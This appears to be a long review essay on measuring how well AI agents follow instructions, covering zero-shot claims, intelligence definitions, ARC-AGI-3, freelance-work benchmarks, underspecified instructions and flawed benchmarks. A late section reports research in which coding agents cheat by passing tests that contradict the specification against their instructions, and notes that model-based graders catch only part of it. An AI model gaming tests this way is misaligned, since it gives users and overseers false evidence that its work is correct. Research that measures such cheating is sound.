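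A better test would change the meaning of the instructions and check whether the model's predictions change to match. In one experiment in the 2026 paper, participants pressed E if a string of letters was a real word, such as "bloodshed", and R if it wasn't. Swapping E and R in the instructions should reverse people's answers from the first word on. A model that understands the instructions should also reverse its predictions from the first word, before it has seen any responses from which it could infer the new rule.

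Some criticisms of Centaur could hold even if it understood every instruction. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think.

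### How much practice "zero-shot" hides

Developers rarely know whether a model has already had practice on a task. One way to check is to compare its scores on datasets released before and after its training data ends. Changmao Li and Jeffrey Flanigan did this in *Task Contamination* (2023) with GPT-3 and other models of that period. The models did better on the earlier datasets. On classification tasks they couldn't have seen, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

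A developer can prepare a model for a test without leaked questions by training it on more material of the same kind, such as school mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored higher than older ones on popular tests of knowledge and mathematics, given the same amount of pretraining computation. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on the type of test in question, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of that advantage apparently came from preparation for the tests rather than better general ability.

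How often a model has met a concept matters as well. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues studied models trained on images with captions in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the training data and found that performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

$$\text{score}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

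Each equal improvement therefore takes ten times as many examples as the last. Text models show a similar pattern in Kandpal and colleagues' trivia results, where each tenfold increase in relevant documents added about ten percentage points to accuracy on average.

This is a stronger reason to doubt the label "zero-shot" than to doubt that models understand the instruction. A person who has seen thousands of herons and one bittern will be better at finding herons, but will understand "find the bittern" just as well as "find the heron". Frequency mostly affects how well a system does a task after identifying it. The results on unusual bases are more worrying, because a model may do the familiar version of the task instead of the one in the instruction.

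In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Nobody had written down the solutions, so the models can't have retrieved them from their training text. This rules out the crudest version of the recognition hypothesis, that a model can only repeat answers it has seen. The models must also have used the meaning of each problem's exact statement, because a proof of something slightly different would not have solved the problem.

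But "prove or disprove this" is among the most familiar requests in mathematics. A model can be extremely good at carrying it out and still be bad at noticing an unusual condition. Asking for a proof that avoids a standard technique would better test whether the model notices such conditions, especially if it would normally use that technique.

### Form and meaning

Some philosophers and linguists would say that even perfect performance on such tests isn't understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this relation.

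In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can pass for one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and can't give useful advice.

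According to functional accounts, a representation gets its meaning from what it does. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a version of this view in 2022, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Bear" is connected with danger, size and claws, and a model could learn these connections from text. On this view, a system would understand "make a weapon" to the extent that its internal states support the right inferences and actions.

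On functional accounts, a system has at least part of the structure that understanding requires if changing a word's meaning leads to the right change in its behaviour across many new situations. Wu and colleagues tested this with compass directions. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 gave the right coordinates for a set of objects 98% of the time under the usual layout. This fell to 71% with north and south swapped and 23% with east and west swapped, although GPT-4 could state the new directions perfectly. The north-south swap may have been easier because some drawing software has a vertical axis that points downwards. On a functional account, GPT-4 had a partial and rather rigid grasp of these words.

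The same experiments are relevant to Bender and Koller's argument only where it predicts behaviour. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, which responded with nonsense, but current models can give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against their prediction that form alone would not support a useful answer, but no test score can refute their definition of meaning. Many agents no longer fit the argument's premise that a model learns only from text, because they learn from images, the results of their actions or people's reactions as well.

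In 1981, Ned Block raised a more general difficulty with judging understanding from behaviour. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would behave intelligently, but most people would deny that it understood anything. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Block's argument in discussing whether behaviour is enough.

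No real model can work that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model that stores a few bits per weight must handle nearly all of them by some method more compact than storing each one. Behaviour on varied and unpredictable instructions is therefore better evidence of understanding in a real model than in Block's machine, although the model could still rely a good deal on recognising tasks.

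## The case for scoring agents on instructed tasks

People mostly use general-purpose agents by telling them what to do, so a score for following instructions should help predict how useful an agent will be. Instruction-conditioned evaluation provides this score by testing how well an agent follows varied instructions across many tasks. A further argument is that tests based on rewards alone measure trial-and-error learning rather than what the agent already knows, whereas psychologists normally give people instructions when testing them. If these claims are true, a score must come from instructed tasks to be both useful and comparable with people's scores.

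People mostly use agents by giving them instructions. Even an agent that works unattended usually follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand. But users also answer an agent's questions and correct its mistakes, and a test with one fixed instruction leaves this out.

Psychologists rely on instructions. Duncan and colleagues questioned their participants until they could state every rule. This works only if the participant knows the language well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount that the psychologist David Wechsler thought early intelligence tests were unfair to deaf people and to those taking the test in a second language, so he added problems that didn't depend on words. An instructed test measures both how well someone understands the instruction and how well they do the task. A test based on rewards has a similar flaw, since it also measures how well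 they work out what the task is.

### A score from rewards alone

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent at all. They define it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. The set $E$ contains every such environment that a computer program can describe, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length of its shortest program in bits. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one of infinitely many environments and not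 an especially simple one.

Legg and Hutter chose to specify goals through rewards because nobody can explain a goal to an animal, and in 2007 they couldn't assume that a machine would understand commands either. They warned that using rewards makes it hard to separate solving a task from learning what the task is. Language models can now understand commands, so the original reason for using rewards no longer holds.

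Their formula allows environments that give the agent an instruction in English and reward the agent for following it. But the program for such an environment would have to produce English sentences and check whether the agent had complied. If that program were 100,000 bits long, the environment's weight would be $2^{-100{,}000}$. Nearly all the weight goes to environments so simple that knowing about cups, tax returns or Python doesn't help.

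No computer can calculate $K$ exactly, so a practical test has to approximate it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions of intelligence by how exact and simple they are, how useful they are to science, and how close they are to the ordinary meaning of the word. A practical test might show that a definition is far from the ordinary meaning, for instance by giving people and a very simple program the same score.

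### The first prototypes

This happened when Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave a simplified test of this kind to 20 people from a university department. Players moved between coloured squares, as did two other symbols that each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Players received a positive reward for landing on the same square as one symbol and a negative reward for landing on the same square as the other. Each person played seven games with three to nine squares, making 350 moves in total. The opponent was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

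People scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Insa Cabrera had expected people to do better and concluded that the test could not yet measure intelligence across different kinds of system. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, likewise write that the test "fails at placing them on the same scale".

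The set-up explains much of this. The people knew that they should collect positive rewards and which symbol represented them, but nobody told them what the other symbols did. Most worked it out only about halfway through the test. The designers chose meaningless symbols, avoiding a skull for the harmful one, so that nobody could use what they already knew. Q-learning also had help from its developer, who picked its two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, while the people had no practice.

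One more sentence, such as "the star brings rewards and repeats the same route", would have saved the people much of their searching. But they might still have scored badly, because they found the routes hard to memorise. Insa Cabrera blames the choice of environments, which gave players little chance to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other intelligent agents.

Players can use prior knowledge in a reward-based test if its environment looks familiar. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes, where a player collects objects that stand for food and avoids others that stand for things like electric shocks. It comes with 900 tasks based on animal experiments. In a typical test of whether players keep track of hidden objects, a green ball drops behind a wall and the player has to find it. People play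 with a keyboard, and AI systems play through a program that sends them images of the arena. A comparison published in 2022 found that 52 children aged 6 to 10 and 30 AI systems were about equally good at simple navigation, but the children were significantly better at taking detours and finding hidden objects.

An agent can use its prior knowledge in a reward-based test unless the designer removes everything familiar. But such tests are a poor way to test most of what people want from an agent. It would take a great many rewards to convey "turn these measurements into a floor plan", and by then the agent would have had a lot of practice at the task.

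### A score with instructions

An instructed score can be written as

$$S(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\;\mathbb{E}_{e,i}\big[g_k(\pi,e,i)\big]$$

where $k$ is a task, $e$ is an environment chosen at random from those in which the task makes sense, and $i$ is a random wording of the instruction. The grader's verdict $g_k$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over environments and wordings. Testing a household robot on "rinse the cup" in 20 kitchens with 10 wordings would take 200 trials for that one task.

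The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and someone has to choose them. Suppose robot A succeeds at 90% of cooking tasks and 50% of repairs, while robot B succeeds at 60% and 80%. With equal weights, both score 70%. If cooking counts for four fifths of the total, A leads by 82% to 64%. If repairs count for four fifths, B leads by 76% to 58%. No weighting is right for everyone, but a person buying a robot would learn more from weights based on what owners ask for than from weights based on program length.

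A high score doesn't prove that the agent used the instruction. A tester can check this by rerunning the trials without an instruction, and again with an instruction for a different task, grading both sets on the original task. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Instruction | Success at the original task |
|---|---|
| The right one | 70% |
| None | 45% |
| One for a different task | 20% |

The robot does the task 45% of the time without being asked, perhaps because the cup is dirty and already in the sink, so rinsing it is the obvious thing to do. The right instruction adds 25 percentage points. Since the robot fails 55% of the time without an instruction, the instruction turns at least 25 of every 55 failures into successes.

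The wrong instruction lowers success by 25 points compared with none. This suggests that the robot acts on the words, but a confusing sentence could have the same effect. The tester should check how often the robot did the task it named instead. If the robot did that task in most of these trials, it was following the instruction, but if it did neither task, the sentence may just have confused it. The remaining 20% of successes could come from habit or from overlap between the tasks, as when a robot asked to wash all the dishes also rinses the cup.

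The 50-point gap between the right and wrong instructions is the best single measure of whether the content of the instruction matters, because the robot gets a sentence in both cases. Another robot might score 70%, 68% and 66%. It does as well as the first robot with the right instruction, but it hardly uses the instruction, so it would fail when its owner asked for something unusual.

Testers also need several paraphrases of each instruction. One robot could succeed 70% of the time with each of ten wordings, while another always succeeds with seven of them and always fails with the other three. Both have the same average, but an owner can avoid the second robot's failures by rephrasing. Small differences between wordings may be due to chance, which typically shifts each result by four or five percentage points when the true success rate is 70% and each wording gets 100 trials.

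### An agent that can't hear the instruction

In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) ran a version of the no-instruction control in Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. Their agent C-VPT learned to imitate expert play and can't take instructions. C-Steve-1 is C-VPT with further training to pursue a stated goal.

C-VPT scored 97.7% on Crafter's usual test, which measures how reliably an agent reaches 22 achievements during a game. An agent can do very well on this test without following any instructions, because it gets credit for each achievement whenever it happens to reach it.

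The researchers then set six short tasks, such as making a stone sword, and ran each 100 times. The agent started with the materials it needed but had only ten moves, too few to try everything. C-Steve-1 succeeded in 87.8% of trials on average, ranging from 79% for the stone pickaxe to 100% for placing a furnace. C-VPT did much worse, especially with the furnace and the stone tools, which it rarely made by chance in so few moves.

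This is good evidence that C-Steve-1 uses its instructions, but the two agents were trained differently, so the comparison also includes any other effects of the extra training. Running C-Steve-1 itself without an instruction would have been a cleaner test, and it should be easy because the agent's training included examples with no goal. Swapping instructions would also have been informative, because the starting materials hint at the task. Three pieces of wood and one stone are enough to make either a stone sword or a pickaxe.

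How much detail an instruction gives can matter far more than its exact words. When C-Steve-1 started with nothing and was told only to get an iron pickaxe, it failed all 100 times. When a hand-written planning program broke the goal into steps and gave it one at a time, it succeeded 44 times. With a language model doing the planning, it succeeded 22 times. The language model sometimes wrote plans suited to the similar game Minecraft, where players can pick up a table and carry it with them, but this is impossible in Crafter. Prior knowledge can mislead an agent when a situation only looks familiar. A one-line goal and a list of steps also require different amounts of planning from the agent, so it would be a mistake to average their results as if they were paraphrases.

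### How much the wording matters

Language models have sometimes been extremely sensitive to the form of a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from an old model, but it shows why a result from a single prompt can be misleading.

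Some of this sensitivity may come from the grading. Benchmarks often grade answers by searching the model's output for a fixed pattern. If one template leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write "the second option is correct", a strict program may accept only the first answer, although both are right. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

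This explanation works best for questions with short answers. If one wording leads an agent to delete the wrong file, a better grader won't undo the mistake. A language model used as a judge may also grade too generously and miss real differences.

Agents add a further complication because they receive the instruction along with a system prompt, a format for issuing commands and rules about when to stop. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into a common harness, keeping the original tasks and success criteria. On a retail customer service test, GPT-4o had beaten the older GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original harness, but it lost by 28.7% to 55.7% in the new one. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the original harness had often failed to read its commands.

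Zhu and colleagues changed several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of wording. The figures do support the researchers' view that an agent's score depends on the model, harness and environment together. Publishing all three and the instructions with the score would help.

Training on varied wordings can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues trained a model to match short clips from Crafter with captions, with or without 39 paraphrases of each caption. They then tested it on new captions such as "safe resting spot". The right caption was among the model's top five choices 31.8% of the time without the paraphrases and 83.6% with them.

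### Treating people and machines alike

A comparison between people and models can be unfair even when both get the same questions. *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (Lampinen, 2024), which Ying and colleagues cite, re-examined research in which people did better than language models at sentences like "The dogs that the man near the trees feeds are old." The people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had been given only the sentences. After a short prompt, with much less material than the people's training, large models did better than the people had. The earlier data also suggested that people might have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practised.

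In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank found that models did worse when a test required more abilities beyond the one it was meant to measure. The effect was largest for smaller models and those with less training. For example, one can test a model's grammar by checking which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability, or by asking it which one is grammatical. To answer the question, the model also has to understand what "grammatical" means and reply in the right form. An instructed test can therefore underestimate a weak model's knowledge. But failing to understand the question still counts as a failure if someone wants to use the model through instructions.

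The answer key may be wrong too. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks about everyday reasoning, social situations and morality. On average, they agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. In one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, less than guessing would give. If a model scores 90% on such a test, it may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers. Ying and colleagues recommend recording how people's answers vary, at least for questions with no objectively right answer.

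A fair comparison between people and models therefore needs the same instructions, comparable practice and a grader that accepts good answers from both. Comparable practice is hard to define, because a person may have 30 years of experience and a model may have been trained on trillions of tokens of text, and no test can remove either.

### Measuring how quickly an agent learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that this background is exactly what a measure of intelligence should correct for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill alone then reveals little about the system's intelligence. Leaving out some weights, his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills has the form

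$$\text{intelligence}\;\propto\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is what it has learned from practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond both. Two agents that follow instructions equally well can differ greatly on this measure if one needed a thousand times as much practice.

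This is a serious objection to using an instructed score as a measure of intelligence. It matters less to someone who only wants the work done, just as clients rarely mind that their accountant studied for years. The formula also can't be applied directly to large language models, because nobody knows how to measure their priors.

The latest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, avoids the difficulty by using small, unfamiliar games that require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve all of the games, and it compares models with people by the number of actions they need.

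In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. With another harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also depended on the second harness. The winner of a separate competition for open systems that can run offline scored 72.56%.

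*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores as a reason for doubt. The harness clearly matters, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that lets a model do the same arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. Even with that harness, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the games for itself.

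ARC-AGI-3 refutes part of the argument for instructed tasks, because it shows that a tester can also compare agents with people fairly by giving instructions to neither. It is less clear whether the result is good evidence about ordinary work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

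### Paid work from a written brief

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work of that kind. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. The agent gets each project's written brief and accompanying files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

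When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance typically shifts a score by about three points, so Fable's lead is far too large to be luck.

GPT-6 Astra therefore almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3, at least with the right harness, but failed about four fifths of the freelance projects. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly is evidently not enough to produce a floor plan that a client would accept. For deciding whether to give an agent such work, the 21% score on the freelance projects is much more useful than the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

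In terms of the formula for $S$, the index gives every project the same weight and uses only the brief's original wording. A control without instructions would add little, because an agent could rarely guess from the files alone what the client wanted. Paraphrased briefs would be more useful, since the present score can't show how often the client's wording caused an agent to fail. The score also counts a nearly finished animation as a failure, the same as an empty file. Unlike a freelancer, the agent can't ask the client about anything the brief leaves out.

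## What instructions leave out, and when the grader disagrees with them

An instruction can leave out something that even its writer doesn't know. Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows this instruction exactly will charge many customers twice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce TiGanEval, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice needs the user doesn't know about.

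The instruction here is to pay again after a timeout, but the task requires the shop to charge each order exactly once. The grader checks the conditions its author thought of, which may differ from both. Let $S$ be the set of conditions that the instruction states and $R$ the set that the task requires. An instruction is underspecified if $R$ contains a condition that $S$ doesn't.

*TestJack* counts implied requirements as part of the request, but $S$ covers only what the words ask for. Separating stated requirements from implied ones lets us measure how well an agent infers the implied ones. In the shop example, the owner's request is wrong as well as incomplete. $S$ includes paying again, which the agent must avoid when the first payment went through, so $S$ conflicts with $R$.

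### How often the first instruction is incomplete

Liu and colleagues had people read 100 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from what had already appeared in the session. That material included error messages and results from the agent's own work, so the agent couldn't have inferred all of these requirements at the start.

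The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or pushed back against it on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Users also push back when an agent makes a mistake, so the 50.2% overstates how often instructions were at fault. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical, and a language model did most of the labelling. Still, the most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal but corrects the details. Many of them probably had standards they hadn't written down.

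Two newer benchmarks build such corrections into the test. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions and reveals the other requirements as the work goes on. The strongest models completed only about half as many tasks this way, although the final tests were the same. *SWE-Together* (2026) also measures how much correction each agent needs, and found that better agents need less. This measure is useful because two agents can reach the same result while one takes far more of the user's time.

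### Asking the user

An agent that lacks information can ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by removing code and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who answered questions from the full report. In the last condition, the prompt required the agents to ask questions.

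Every model did better when it could ask questions, with success rates up to 74% higher than with the short report alone. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full report, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The models often didn't ask questions when they needed to. In another experiment, the researchers randomly gave agents full or short reports and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the short reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessarily on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the 3% rate in SWE-chat, which includes sessions from 2026, suggests that agents still seldom ask.

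The better models also asked more useful questions. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked the user roughly six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code.

Unlike real users, the simulated user was always available and patient. More importantly, asking can only recover what the user knows. The person who reported the pyreverse problem couldn't have known that the tests would look for a function called get_annotation, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the name. The shop owner also doesn't know that most of the timed-out payments went through, but the agent can find that out from the logs.

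### When only the project has the answer

TiGanEval consists of 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The project contains evidence for all five in its code, its records or the results of experiments that the agent can run. A language model drafted the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts reviewed and repaired the drafts. The first instruction states none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

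Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the full condition, the instruction states all five requirements. In the partial condition, the agent gets the incomplete instruction and a system prompt telling it to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project. In the literal condition, the instruction is the same incomplete one, but the system prompt allows only what the owner explicitly requests.

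With the incomplete instruction, an agent can submit its work up to four times. After each failure, a simulated owner describes one visible problem, such as a customer who paid twice, but doesn't state the rule behind it. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Partial, after four | Full, first attempt |
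|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

The first-attempt success rates of these eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction was incomplete. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the drop, because small drops on each of the five requirements multiply. The average share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points, which is still a large loss.

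How an agent reads the instruction matters. The owner's words were identical in both conditions, yet the share of requirements the models met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one. But the literal prompt forbids any inference, so its results show the least an agent would achieve rather than how agents normally behave.

By their next submission, agents had fixed only 37% to 59% of the problems the owner reported, depending on the model. In one task, the owner reports that a program received a reply in full but never released the connection. The underlying rule also requires the program to release the connection when a reply fails or when the program abandons it halfway. Agents often fixed and tested only the case in the complaint.

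Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition to find the main cause of each.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule that the project documents with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a check that showed the fault but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
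| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| Broke something that had worked | 4 |
| Broke down, for instance by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five causes all involve mishandled evidence and account for 72 of the failures. Liu and colleagues also tested four small open models, which accounted for more than half of the breakdowns. Making an agent write a plan before it changed anything didn't raise the first-attempt success rate of any of the three models that tried it, often because they stopped exploring too early and planned for only part of the task.

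After four attempts with incomplete instructions, the frontier models met 87% as many requirements on software tasks as they did with full instructions, but only 57% as many on research tasks. A program that breaks an unstated rule often produces a visible error, whereas an experiment without a proper control runs without one.

Some of the hidden requirements are debatable. In one task, a nightly check compares the settings of a group of servers with an approved list. If a discrepancy disappears and later returns, the agent's program must create a new entry for it. The project's records imply this convention, but a competent engineer might find reopening the old entry just as reasonable. Giving human engineers the same incomplete instructions would show how much of the loss is the agents' fault. The table also predates the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

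### When the benchmark is at fault

In TiGanEval, reviewers checked that an agent could discover every requirement. Many older benchmarks had no such check. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people looking at each. They flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One reviewer's objection was enough to flag a problem, so these rates are probably too high. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

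In one rejected problem, a user of the Python library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option and asked whether they had missed something. The test required the function to warn that the option would be removed, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI's 2026 audit found similar faults among the problems that had survived. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs. The description given to the agent covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed.

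Memorised answers make such faults worse. A problem from the web framework Django requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. This was one of 31 problems it solved that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. An agent with only the instruction and the old code would have to guess the parameter's name, so tests of this kind reward models for having seen the answer.

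If the problems outside the audit were all sound, an agent that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, so agents could gain little more without memorisation or luck. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorisation. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

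### Passing the tests against the instruction

A grader can also reward an agent for disobeying its instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written specification. In one problem, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The prompt includes instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

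On problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when a single test was altered to contradict the specification. When the tests also contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time. On short, single-file problems with one test altered to contradict the specification, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

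On short problems whose tests contradicted the specification, passing the tests counted as cheating. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest. Calling the first figure cheating is a stretch, because the loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a model that passed was still obeying half of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 also passed more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked them only to follow the specification. The harness kept reporting failed tests and allowing further attempts, which may have suggested that passing was what mattered.

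Letting the models flag a problem for a human and end the task also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable problems.

These models are now old, and more recent tests show very large differences between developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

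ImpossibleBench removes every honest way to pass, while Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, so these figures don't show that cheating fell from 76% to 0.8% in a year. But GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and its low rate shows that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often.

### Language models as graders

A test can check only what its author wrote down in advance, so for many tasks the grader has to be a person or another model. A household agent might be told to put a coffee cup in the sink, turn the water on and off, and pick the cup up again. It finishes with the cup in its hand and the tap off, perhaps just as it started. A grader that looks only at the final image can't tell whether the agent did anything.

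*Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* deals with this in two steps. A vision-language model first describes what changed after each action, then compares that description with the instruction and gives a score from 0 for no progress to 3 for complete success. In simulated homes, it almost never counted a failure as a success. But the second step uses only the description, so it can't correct errors from the first.

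Other graders are too generous, like the one in *ZapGPT* that gave cells high marks for drifting apart when they hadn't clearly done so. Model-based graders also miss cheating. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones from SWE-bench.

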